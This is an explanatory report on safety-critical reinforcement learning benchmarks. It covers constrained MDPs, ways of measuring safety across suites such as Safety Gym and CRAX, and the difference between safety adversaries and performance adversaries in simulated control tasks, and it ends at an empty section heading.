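# Safety-critical benchmarks for reinforcement learning with safety adversaries and performance adversaries

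## Reinforcement learning with constraints and adversaries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A safety-critical benchmark is a set of test tasks, usually simulated, that scores a program on how well it does a task and on whether it stays within limits such as not colliding or falling over. Some of these benchmarks add an adversary, a source of disturbances that works against the program during the test. The adversary may try to lower the task score or to make the program break the limits, and a program that copes well with one kind of attack can do badly with the other.

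In one example task, a cart with a pole balanced on top must reach a target position on a track as fast as possible without letting the pole tip too far. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the pole's angle must stay within 0.2 of upright (presumably in radians, which makes it about 11 degrees).

### The basic vocabulary

The program that acts is the agent, and the world it acts on is the environment. *Part 1* of OpenAI's tutorial on the field's key concepts defines a state as a complete description of the environment at one moment. For the cart, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An observation is whatever part of the state the agent receives. Researchers often use one symbol for both states and observations, which matters little unless someone tampers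 with the sensors. An action is what the agent does at one step, here a sideways push on the cart with a strength between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right).

A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It can always give the same action for the same input, or draw an action at random with probabilities that depend on the input. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its parameters.

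At every step the environment also gives a reward, which is a number. For the cart, this number might increase as the target gets closer. One run of the task is an episode, its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Some researchers sum the rewards over a fixed number of steps, while others use the discounted return, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a reward now worth more than the same reward later, and it keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100.

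The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. For example, when a cart's pole is already leaning hard to the right, a few pushes are good and many are bad, and the Q-function distinguishes between them. An attacker can also use an estimate of the Q-function to find the action with the lowest expected return.

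Nearly all of this work happens in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the present state and the action. A fallen pole does no damage there, and a tester can add a push of any size at any step. The experiments often use two standard learning algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) improves a policy using freshly gathered experience, keeping each new version close to the last. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns from stored experience as well as new experience, and adds a bonus to the objective for keeping the policy's actions somewhat random. In their basic form, both maximise return without enforcing any limit.

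### Why safety gets its own specification

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues against relying on reward penalties for safety, such as subtracting from the reward whenever the pole leans too far. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty and cannot check before training which size will produce the intended level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the cart rushes to the target and lets the pole tip, and if it is too large, the agent may never learn the task and the cart just balances where it started. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not guarantee safety during training, which matters when training happens on a real machine rather than in a simulator.

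Ray and colleagues argued for constraints partly because system safety engineers write requirements as hazards to avoid. Meeting such a requirement by a wider margin eventually stops being useful. For example, a pole well within its permitted angle does not need to be straighter. A constraint captures this with a threshold, whereas a penalty that grows with the angle makes the agent keep giving up speed for unnecessary uprightness. Ray and colleagues also conjectured that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do. A rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

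Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make systems act as their users intend, doubt that constraints help much, because someone must still write them, and a badly written constraint produces an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. Ray and colleagues replied that constraints are compatible with methods that learn a specification from human data, because such methods can learn costs as easily as rewards. That seems right, but it mostly shows that constraints don't hinder those methods. They also claimed that separating costs from rewards makes safety requirements easier to learn, but this was a conjecture at the time.

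*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger argument for constraints by describing a simple task that tuning penalty weights cannot reliably solve. An agent moves among three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer regions and as much of the rest as it can in the middle one. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably produces this policy. If one outer region has the higher weight, the best policy for the weighted sum never visits the other. If the weights are equal, several policies tie for best, and some of them still neglect a region.

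### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward and a rule for how the state changes, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds a cost and a cost limit. A cost is a non-negative number that the environment charges at a step for breaking a constraint. The agent's problem is then

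$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le d ,$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the action, $\pi$ the policy, $r$ the reward, $c$ the cost and $d$ the cost limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways an episode may go. In words: among the policies whose expected total cost stays within the limit, find the one with the highest expected return.

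For the cart, $c$ could be 1 at each step where the pole leans beyond 0.2 and 0 otherwise. With no discounting, as in Ray and colleagues' benchmark, a limit of 5 would allow an average of five bad steps per episode. Li and colleagues use a stricter formulation that allows no violations. They define a constraint function $h(x)$ that is non-negative in allowed states and negative in all others, and require $h(x_t) \ge 0$ at every step. For the cart, $h(x)$ could be $0.2 - |\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle.

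The usual way to train under a cost limit is the Lagrangian method, which adds the constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. The agent maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Meanwhile the training program updates the weight by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $J_c$ is the policy's current expected total cost and $\alpha$ a small step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls while there is room to spare, so nobody has to guess it beforehand. Kushwaha and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as the price of a violation. That price can be steep: over 18 simulated navigation tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO with this addition cut the average cost in excess of the limit to about 3 per cent of plain PPO's, and the return to 24 per cent.

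In the three-region task, the method's weights never settle on one good policy. When the agent neglects a region, that region's weight climbs until the agent goes there, and then the other region falls behind. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the behaviour over the whole run satisfies the constraints with close to the best possible reward, but only while the updates continue. If training stops, the final policy may ignore a region. They therefore give the weights to the policy as an extra input and keep updating them while the agent is in use. A Lagrangian method could therefore score quite differently on a benchmark that tests a frozen policy than on one that tests the whole run.

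### The two-player zero-sum Markov game

So far nothing pushes back. In a two-player zero-sum Markov game a second player also acts at every step, the next state depends on both actions, and whatever one player gains the other loses:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(x_t,u_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the adversary's action and $\mu$ its policy. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return against the adversary's most damaging response. In the cart task of Li and colleagues, the adversary also pushes the cart sideways, with at most half the agent's strength. Some such limit, called an attack budget, is necessary because an adversary with unlimited force would beat every policy, and the test could not distinguish between them.

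Real carts rarely face an adversary, but engineers assume one because a simulator never matches the machine exactly. Robust control theory lets them treat a wrong mass, a noisy sensor or a gust of wind as an outside disturbance. A policy that withstands the worst disturbance within the budget also withstands milder ones, though it may be more cautious than ordinary conditions require. In some settings, the opponent is real. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it, and hesitation may invite others to close the gap. Random noise is a poor model of these disturbances because they depend on the agent's own policy.

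### Where safe and robust reinforcement learning meet

Research on safe reinforcement learning developed around the constrained process, and its methods mostly assume that nobody interferes. Research on robust reinforcement learning developed around the game. In a well-known example from 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained the agent and its adversary together as two neural networks. Li and colleagues credit the method with steadier training and agents whose performance, measured by reward, held up well under disturbance. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, observed that most robust methods define both attack and defence in terms of reward, and that nobody had formally studied whether an agent still keeps to its constraints when its observations are attacked.

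The two fields have always overlapped somewhat. In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández already counted worst-case return among the criteria for safe learning, and a smaller body of work requires constraints to hold even when the model of the environment is somewhat wrong. Still, Kushwaha and colleagues treat the fields as separate problems, one about uncertainty and the other about explicit limits, with some shared techniques.

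Constraints and adversaries can't simply be combined because, as Ganguly and colleagues point out, the disturbance that most harms the reward may not be the one that most harms the constraint. The Lagrangian method merges reward and cost into a single score, and an adversary trained against that score can miss the dangerous disturbance altogether. As an invented example, suppose the cart's cost limit is 1. A steady headwind leaves it with a reward of 2 and a cost of 0, while a series of well-timed nudges leaves it with a reward of 9 and a cost of 5. At $\lambda = 1$, the combined score is 2 under the headwind and 4 under the nudges, so the adversary, which minimizes the score, picks the headwind. It would pick the nudges only if $\lambda$ were above 1.4, but the measured cost under the headwind is 0, so the update lowers $\lambda$ further. Training ends with a policy that looks safe but would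 far exceed the cost limit under the nudges.

The Lagrangian method relies on strong duality, which means that the best value of the weighted problem, with a well-chosen weight, equals the best value of the constrained problem. Ma, Chen and colleagues, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, show that strong duality does not generally hold when the constraint must hold in the worst case, so methods built on it may fail to find the best safe policy. Ganguly and colleagues respond with a large fixed penalty that applies only when the policy violates its constraint. *TCRL* (2026) keeps training against an adversary and adds a separate estimate of the worst-case cost at each state, to defend against disturbances that are linked from one time step to the next.

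The disturbances that are worst for safety can differ from those that are worst for reward, so the adversaries need separate names. From here on, this report uses the terms of Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2023 and in a journal version in 2024. A safety adversary chooses disturbances to make the agent violate its constraints as badly as possible, and a performance adversary chooses them to make the total reward as low as possible. Li and colleagues trained one of each and tested every policy against both, and also with no adversary.

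## What a safety benchmark counts as safe

A safety adversary tries to make an agent less safe, and benchmarks measure safety in different ways. Some average the number of unsafe steps per episode, while others allow none. A few also track safety violations during training. The choice of measure matters even without an adversary, because a policy can pass by one measure and fail badly by another.

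### Four ways to measure safety

The most common measure is the expected total cost of an episode, which has to stay within a cost limit $d$:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d ,$$

where $T$ is the last step. This is the constraint from the constrained Markov decision process, without the discounting. Testers estimate it by running the policy for many episodes and averaging the totals. A policy may break the constraint now and then, and even have a terrible episode, as long as enough good episodes make up for it.

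The stricter rule of Li and colleagues allows no violation at any step:

$$h(x_t)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } t=0,\dots,T .$$

An episode counts as safe only if every step satisfies the constraint. If the environment supplies costs instead of a constraint function, this means $c_t=0$ at every step, which is the same as a cost limit of zero because costs are never negative.

Neither rule necessarily takes account of how bad a violation was. For that, a tester can record the worst constraint value that the trajectory reaches:

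$$\min_{0\le t\le T} h(x_t).$$

Researchers call the lowest value that $h(x)$ reaches the safety value, and a safety adversary tries to lower it. In the cart task, where $h(x)=0.2-|\theta|$, the safety value is −0.01 if the pole leans to 0.21 and −0.4 if it leans to 0.6. A cost of 1 per bad step treats the two leans as equal.

The last measure covers the training period. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate:

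$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of training steps}} .$$

With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the average cost per training episode stays within the limit if the cost rate $\rho_c$ is at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues count every cost, including costs within the limit, because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They acknowledge that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

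Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, count only the excess over the limit:

$$\text{CumViol}(\pi)=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt ,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. Suppose one run has a steady cost of 25 and another spends half its time at 0 and half at 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the cumulative violation is 0 for the steady run and 0.5 for the other. So this measure catches swings that the cost rate misses, though only swings in the average. It cannot detect a few disastrous episodes among many harmless ones.

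### Two policies under a limit of 25

An invented example shows how far the measures can differ. A tester runs two policies for 100 episodes each, with a cost of 1 per bad step and a cost limit of 25. Policy A has a cost of 24 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 95 episodes and 400 in the other five.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | 24 | 20 |
| Episodes with any violation | 100 | 5 |
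| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean cost of the five worst episodes | 24 | 400 |

Both policies pass on the mean, where B looks safer. Both fail a rule that allows no violation at any step. B also has fewer episodes with a violation, but it does much worse on any measure of the worst episodes. Either policy could do better on the worst constraint value, because a count of bad steps doesn't show how far the agent went past the boundary.

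Which policy is safer depends on how bad steps cause harm. If every bad step causes a little wear on a machine, B is safer because it has fewer of them. If a long run of bad steps means a crash, B crashes in one episode out of 20, while A may never crash.

Ray and colleagues list two constraints from earlier research that would separate the policies. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may reach some level $C$:

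$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t\ge C\Big)\le \delta .$$

With $C=25$ and $\delta=0.01$, A passes and B fails. The other constraint uses the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 5 per cent, this average is 24 for A and 400 for B (last row of the table).

These measures need many episodes. B's true mean is 20, but a ten-episode test can't produce that result. If each of B's episodes has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, the test contains no bad episode about 60 per cent of the time, and the tester reports a mean of 0. Otherwise the mean is at least 40 and B fails.

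### What the suites charge for

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, set the pattern for later suites. A simulated robot moves around a cluttered floor to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box. The robot can be a simple point that turns and moves, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged walker. The things to avoid include circular danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

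In the experiments, the cost was 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Brushing a vase counted the same as driving into a moving object, and doing both at once counted the same as doing either. Users of the software set their own cost limit. Ray and colleagues used 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a robot could do something unsafe in 2.5 per cent of steps and still pass. That would be a lot of contact for a robot working near people, though Ray and colleagues described the obstacles as inspired by robotics problems, not as exact simulations of them.

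*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software that connected it to its physics engine stopped receiving updates. It kept the original robots and tasks and added new ones, including a pair of robotic hands, tasks with several agents, and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. It also added speed limits, so the robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost if it exceeds the limit.

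*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, setting the target cost to zero for every safe learning method it tests. Its 72 test suites include robot arms and a flying drone, and tasks such as chasing moving targets or keeping them out of a protected area. The Lagrangian methods and the methods that enforce the constraint at each policy update had trouble reaching zero cost, so training with that target evidently doesn't produce a policy with zero violations.

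GUARD also has "ghosts", danger zones that drift towards the robot and so act as a crude opponent within the task. They follow the same cost rule as stationary hazards, but replacing hazards with ghosts raised the cost of an unconstrained agent for every robot. To compare tasks, Zhao and colleagues divide each method's cost by the cost of that unconstrained agent. This score measures improvement over the unconstrained agent, so an unsafe policy can still score well. If the unconstrained agent has a cost of 500, a normalised score of 0.1 means a cost of 50.

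Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a suite called Safety-MuJoCo because they thought speed limits alone left out the robot's "health", such as whether it falls or bends a joint too far. The cost formulas only partly follow through on this. In the two-legged walking task, the cost at each step is

$$c_t=\alpha_c\sum_i a_i^2 ,$$

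where $a_i$ is the strength of the command to joint $i$ and $\alpha_c$ is a weight. That is a charge for energy. A walker that has fallen over and stopped moving its joints incurs no cost under this formula. The one-legged hopper and the humanoid do have an extra cost of 1 when the body leaves its permitted range.

The cost limits in these experiments also vary widely. Gu and colleagues used 40 for the walker, 1,200 for a humanoid learning to stand up, and 0.5 for a speed-limited four-legged robot from another suite. The units differ from task to task, so a cost of 30 could be excellent in one and a failure in another.

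### CRAX and the present state

CRAX (2026) runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. It has eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Three involve moving through an arena with hazards. In the others, a robot has to walk below a speed limit, crouch under a low ceiling, place its feet between danger zones, walk with some legs off the ground, or reach a target with an arm. Some costs are 0 or a fixed charge, and others increase with the size of the violation. Under the low ceiling, for example, the cost at each step is

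$$c_t=w\,\frac{\max(0,\;h_t-h_{\max})}{\delta},$$

where $h_t$ is here the robot's height, $h_{\max}$ the permitted height, and $w$ and $\delta$ set the scale.

The limit is again 25 per episode, but episodes last 200 steps in the reaching task and 2,000 in the speed-limit task, so the allowance per step is 0.125 in the first and 0.0125 in the second. The formal definition requires expected cost to stay within the limit from every starting state, but in the experiments Tomilin and colleagues called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25. Policy B from the invented example would pass a test of that size about 70 per cent of the time.

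CRAX's main advance over Safety-Gymnasium is speed. On three shared tasks, Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 simulation steps per second. CRAX reached about 340,000 on the humanoid task and about a million on the other two, or 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few simulations ran in parallel. Tomilin and colleagues completed their evaluation in two weeks on one processor, and estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

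They used the speed partly to check how many training runs a fair comparison needs, since results vary with each run's random seed. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Ray and colleagues used three seeds in 2019, so small differences in their results probably mean little.

P3O, which raises a penalty while the policy exceeds the limit, most often had the highest reward among the safe methods, winning eight of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy, won six. PPO with the Lagrangian method was safe in 23 combinations but won only two. Plain PPO also won two, because its ordinary behaviour happened to stay within the limit.

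These counts depend heavily on a strict cost cutoff of 25. On the easiest navigation task, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, so it counted as unsafe. The Lagrangian method won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Plain PPO had a cost of 1,153 on the easiest speed-limit task and also counted as unsafe, just as FOCOPS did.

A policy can also pass while achieving nothing, so a safety percentage means little without the reward. In the hardest version of the leg-lifting task, a six-legged robot has to walk with four feet off the ground. The Lagrangian method passed with a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0. P3O won the task with a reward of 0.1, while plain PPO got 15.6 by ignoring the rule.

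Tightening the limit also reduces reward. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 25 to 15 for the Lagrangian method, the agent lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the limit to 35. Learning from camera images reduced reward and made safety less reliable. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, not even plain PPO.

Results at the end of training also don't show the violations that happened during it. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian variants on five of the eight easiest tasks, but it had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight. On the speed-limit task, its average excess was larger than the cost limit itself. All four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked on that task finished within the limit, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training.

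### Why the spread of costs matters

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a library of safe learning algorithms, plots the distribution of costs across all training episodes instead of only the average. It covers four tasks, with five seeds each, to show how high the extreme costs go and how many episodes stay below the limit.

On this view, the Lagrangian method looks aggressive. It reached high rewards, but its costs oscillated strongly and its worst episodes had very high costs. The costs oscillate because the weight lags behind them. Many bad episodes may pass before the weight is high enough to change the agent's behaviour, and the agent then stays cautious until the weight falls again. The average cost over a whole cycle can be close to the limit even though the agent spends much of its time above it.

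One remedy is to adjust the weight with a PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering that also responds to how quickly an error is changing and how long it has lasted. OmniSafe reports that this markedly reduced the extremes. Tomilin and colleagues similarly found that the PID version had less cumulative violation than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either exceeded the limit.

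The two sources report different results for other methods. In OmniSafe's plots, P3O kept a larger share of its episodes below the limit than the Lagrangian method did, but in CRAX it had more cumulative violation. PPOSauté, which gives the agent its remaining safety budget as an input, had small extremes in OmniSafe but often behaved like plain PPO in CRAX. The tasks, software and measures all differ, so neither result refutes the other. Results also depend on a method's settings. When Tomilin and colleagues raised one PPOSauté setting from 0.99 to 0.999, its cost on the easiest navigation task fell from 93.6 to 0.2, and its reward fell from 34.6 to −0.6.

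OmniSafe's plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This makes the plots easier to read, but it can hide the rare disasters that a safety test needs to show. In the invented example, policy B's costs have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 87, so the cut-off would be about 282. The filter would delete all five episodes with a cost of 400 and leave only the 95 episodes with a cost of zero.

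### What a speed limit says about danger

The speed-limit tasks have the simplest cost of all. In CRAX's default version it is

$$c_t=w\,\mathbf{1}[v_t>\tau],$$

which is a fixed charge $w$ whenever the speed $v_t$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. This has only a loose connection with physical danger. A humanoid running across an empty plain harms nobody, while one walking into a person at a permitted speed might. The formula leaves out how heavy the robot is, what is near it and whether it hits anything. It has no charge for falling either. In fact, a fall ends the episode, and an agent that falls early has less time to accumulate cost, though it also gives up reward.

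Tomilin and colleagues set the thresholds at 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the speed that an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches, not from injury data. At the easiest level, the limit is 3.21 metres per second for a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah and 0.74 for a one-legged hopper, though nothing suggests that the hopper is more dangerous at a given speed. The thresholds make the task difficult for each body, which is a sensible aim for a test of learning algorithms.

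I think the best defence of simple constraints, such as a speed limit, is that they reliably conflict with the reward. Speed earns reward but too much of it incurs cost, so a tester can see whether a method keeps a measured quantity under a limit when exceeding it would earn more reward. A method that can't do this with one number is unlikely to do it with something as complicated as the risk of hurting a bystander.

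Simple constraints are also easy to reproduce. A standard robot model and one threshold specify almost the whole task, so researchers can build it in two simulators and compare the results. Tomilin and colleagues did this with a four-legged robot and a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. In both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, the Lagrangian method reached a reward close to 3,000, with a cost that oscillated around 25, but it took about 1.0 million steps to plateau in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. They could not compare the navigation tasks this way because they had deliberately made their versions harder than the originals.

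Part of the crudeness would be easy to fix with a cost that grows as the robot goes further over the speed limit, such as CRAX's optional $w\max(0,\,v_t-\tau)$. This gives a robot at twice the limit a higher cost than one slightly over it, but still doesn't account for what the robot might hit.

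## Safety adversaries and performance adversaries defined

When a benchmark measures safety and reward separately, an adversary can attack either one. In Li and colleagues' tests, the safety adversary and the performance adversary can use the same disturbances and differ only in their objectives. The safety adversary minimises the lowest value that the constraint function $h(x)$ reaches, and the performance adversary minimises the discounted sum of rewards.

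### The two objectives

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of disturbances that the attack budget allows. At each step the adversary picks a disturbance $a_t$ from $\mathcal{A}$ according to its own policy $\mu$, and the next state is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,a_t)$, where $f$ stands for the rules of the environment. For an agent that starts in state $x$ and follows policy $\pi$, the worst outcomes are

$$V_h^{\pi}(x)=\min_{\mu}\,\min_{t\ge 0} h(x_t)
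\qquad\text{and}\qquad
V^{\pi}(x)=\min_{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(x_t,u_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first number is the safety value of the policy at $x$: the lowest $h$ that any adversary within the budget can force. A $\mu$ that achieves this minimum is a safety adversary for $\pi$, and a $\mu$ that achieves the second minimum is a performance adversary for $\pi$. Both depend on the policy, so the worst disturbance for one agent may be harmless to another. (Attackers that falsify the agent's observations work through a different channel and need their own definitions.)

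The two definitions also differ when the agent or the adversary acts at random. Li and colleagues take the lowest $h$ over every possible trajectory, however unlikely, but they average the reward. A one-in-a-million chance of tipping the pole therefore lowers the safety value as much as a certain fall would, but hardly affects the return.

When a task has several constraints, Li and colleagues set $h$ to the smallest of the separate constraint functions. Suppose the cart must also stay within 2 metres of the centre of the track, so that $h(x)=\min\{0.2-|\theta|,\;2-|p|\}$, where $p$ is its position. Driving the cart half a metre too far gives $h=-0.5$, and tipping the pole 0.3 too far gives $h=-0.3$, so a safety adversary that can do either chooses the first. If the position and its limit were in kilometres, the adversary would choose the second. Changing the units therefore changes which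 violation counts as worst, even though the same states violate the constraints.

### A line of integers

An invented example is small enough to work out by hand. The agent stands at an integer position $x$ and starts at 2. At each step the agent chooses $u$ and the adversary chooses $a$, each from −1, 0 and 1, and the new position is

$$x'=x+u+a .$$

The constraint function is $h(x)=3-x$, so positions up to 3 are allowed. The reward at each step equals the position, which draws the agent towards the boundary.

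Policy A moves up to the boundary and stays there. It plays +1 below 3, 0 at 3, and −1 above 3. Policy B stops one cell short. It plays +1 at $x\le 1$, 0 at 2, and −1 at $x\ge 3$.

The performance adversary always plays −1. This cancels A's upward move, so A stays at 2. B moves from 2 to 1 and stays there, because its own +1 cancels the adversary's push. The safety adversary always plays +1. A moves from 2 to 4 in one step, because its own move adds to the push, and B moves up to 3. Both agents then stay where they are, because each plays −1, which cancels the push.

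| Policy | Adversary | Long-run reward per step | Lowest $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3 | 0 |
| A | Performance | 2 | 1 |
| A | Safety | 4 | −1 |
| B | None | 2 | 1 |
| B | Performance | 1 | 1 |
| B | Safety | 3 | 0 |

A tester who ran only the first two conditions would see no violations and would prefer A, which earns one more unit of reward per step than B in both. The performance adversary keeps A further from the boundary than it would be with no adversary. The safety adversary raises B's reward from 2 to 3 because reward on this line increases toward the boundary.

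### Minimum against sum

Each value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the value of the next one. For a policy that always gives the same action in the same state, the two equations are

$$V_h^{\pi}(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}V_h^{\pi}(x')\Big\}$$

$$V^{\pi}(x)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(x,\pi(x),a)+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(x')\Big\},$$

with $x'=f(x,\pi(x),a)$. The first holds because the lowest $h$ from now on is either the present one or the lowest one still to come. The second adds the present reward to the discounted value of everything that follows.

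Good steps can make up for bad ones in a sum, but not in a minimum. Once the cart's pole has leaned to 0.3, $h$ has fallen to −0.1, and balancing the pole afterwards can't raise the safety value above that.

This also means that a safety attack can be brief and well timed, while an attack on a sum of rewards usually has to keep going. Against policy A, a safety adversary could do nothing for a million steps and then play +1 once, and the lowest $h$ would still be −1, just as if it had pushed from the start. A performance adversary that did nothing for those million steps would let A earn 3 on each of them, when it could have held A to 2.

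The equations above take the policy as given. To find the best possible safety value, let the agent choose its action too:

$$V_h^{*}(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}V_h^{*}\big(f(x,u,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this the Isaacs equation in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They point out that the order of the maximum and the minimum gives the disturbance an advantage, since it can react to the action the agent has just chosen. This advantage makes no difference on the integer line, because +1 is the most dangerous push against every action.

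### Why the safety equation needs a discount

A learning program starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly updates the guesses using the right-hand side of the equation. If the update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of guesses by at least a fixed factor, all starting guesses lead to the same solution. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives contraction as the condition that guarantees such learning reaches the equation's unique solution.

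The reward equation is a contraction because of its discount. With $\gamma=0.99$, two sets of guesses that differ by at most 10 will differ by at most 9.9 after one update.

The safety equation has no such factor. Take policy B at position 3 under a steady upward push, where it stays put and $h(3)=0$. The equation becomes

$$V_h(3)=\min\{0,\;V_h(3)\}.$$

The correct value is 0, but every negative number also satisfies the equation, so a program whose estimate is −5 will never correct it. An exact calculation on a small problem can avoid this by starting every estimate at $h(x)$, but a neural network's errors can push an estimate below the true value at any point in training.

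The usual remedy comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory for computing which states a system can keep safe, and Fisac and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning by adding a discount $\gamma_h$ between 0 and 1. With an adversary included, as in Li and colleagues, the equation is

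$$V_h^{\pi}(x)=(1-\gamma_h)\,h(x)+\gamma_h\min\Big\{h(x),\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}V_h^{\pi}(x')\Big\}.$$

The first term is the same for any two sets of guesses, the minimum can't widen the gap between them, and the factor $\gamma_h$ narrows it. At position 3 the equation is now $V_h(3)=\gamma_h\min\{0,V_h(3)\}$, and only 0 satisfies it. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, a wrong guess of −5 moves 1 per cent closer to 0 at each update. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues use a related discount in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, and their numerical approximation also has a single solution.

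The designer uses $\gamma$ in the reward sum to make early rewards count more, but wants a safety constraint to hold at every step, however distant, and uses $\gamma_h$ only to make learning work. The discounted safety equation mixes in the present $h(x)$, which is never lower than the future minimum, so any error this causes makes a state look safer than it is.

Suppose policy A starts at −16 under a steady upward push. It climbs two cells per step and reaches 4 on the tenth step, so its true safety value is −1. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the discounted value is about +0.07, so the start is wrongly classified as safe. With $\gamma_h=0.999$, the discounted value is about −0.89, which is still inexact but has the correct sign.

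Li and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the true safety value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, and then assume that $\gamma_h is close enough to 1. That is reasonable in a proof, but in practice raising $\gamma_h$ also weakens the contraction. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two effects. Its method looks ahead a random number of steps and takes the worst constraint value it observes. It then includes the current estimate for the remaining future only with a certain probability, which falls as the look-ahead gets longer. One parameter keeps the update a contraction, and another controls how far ahead it looks. On simulated and real humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues report better estimates of both the safe region and the margin of safety than with the one-step discounted equation. However, their equation evaluates a single fixed policy and has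 no adversary.

Researchers have not settled on the right discount. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues' version as ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops a discounted equation meant to keep the original meaning of reachability while remaining a contraction.

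### The robust invariant set

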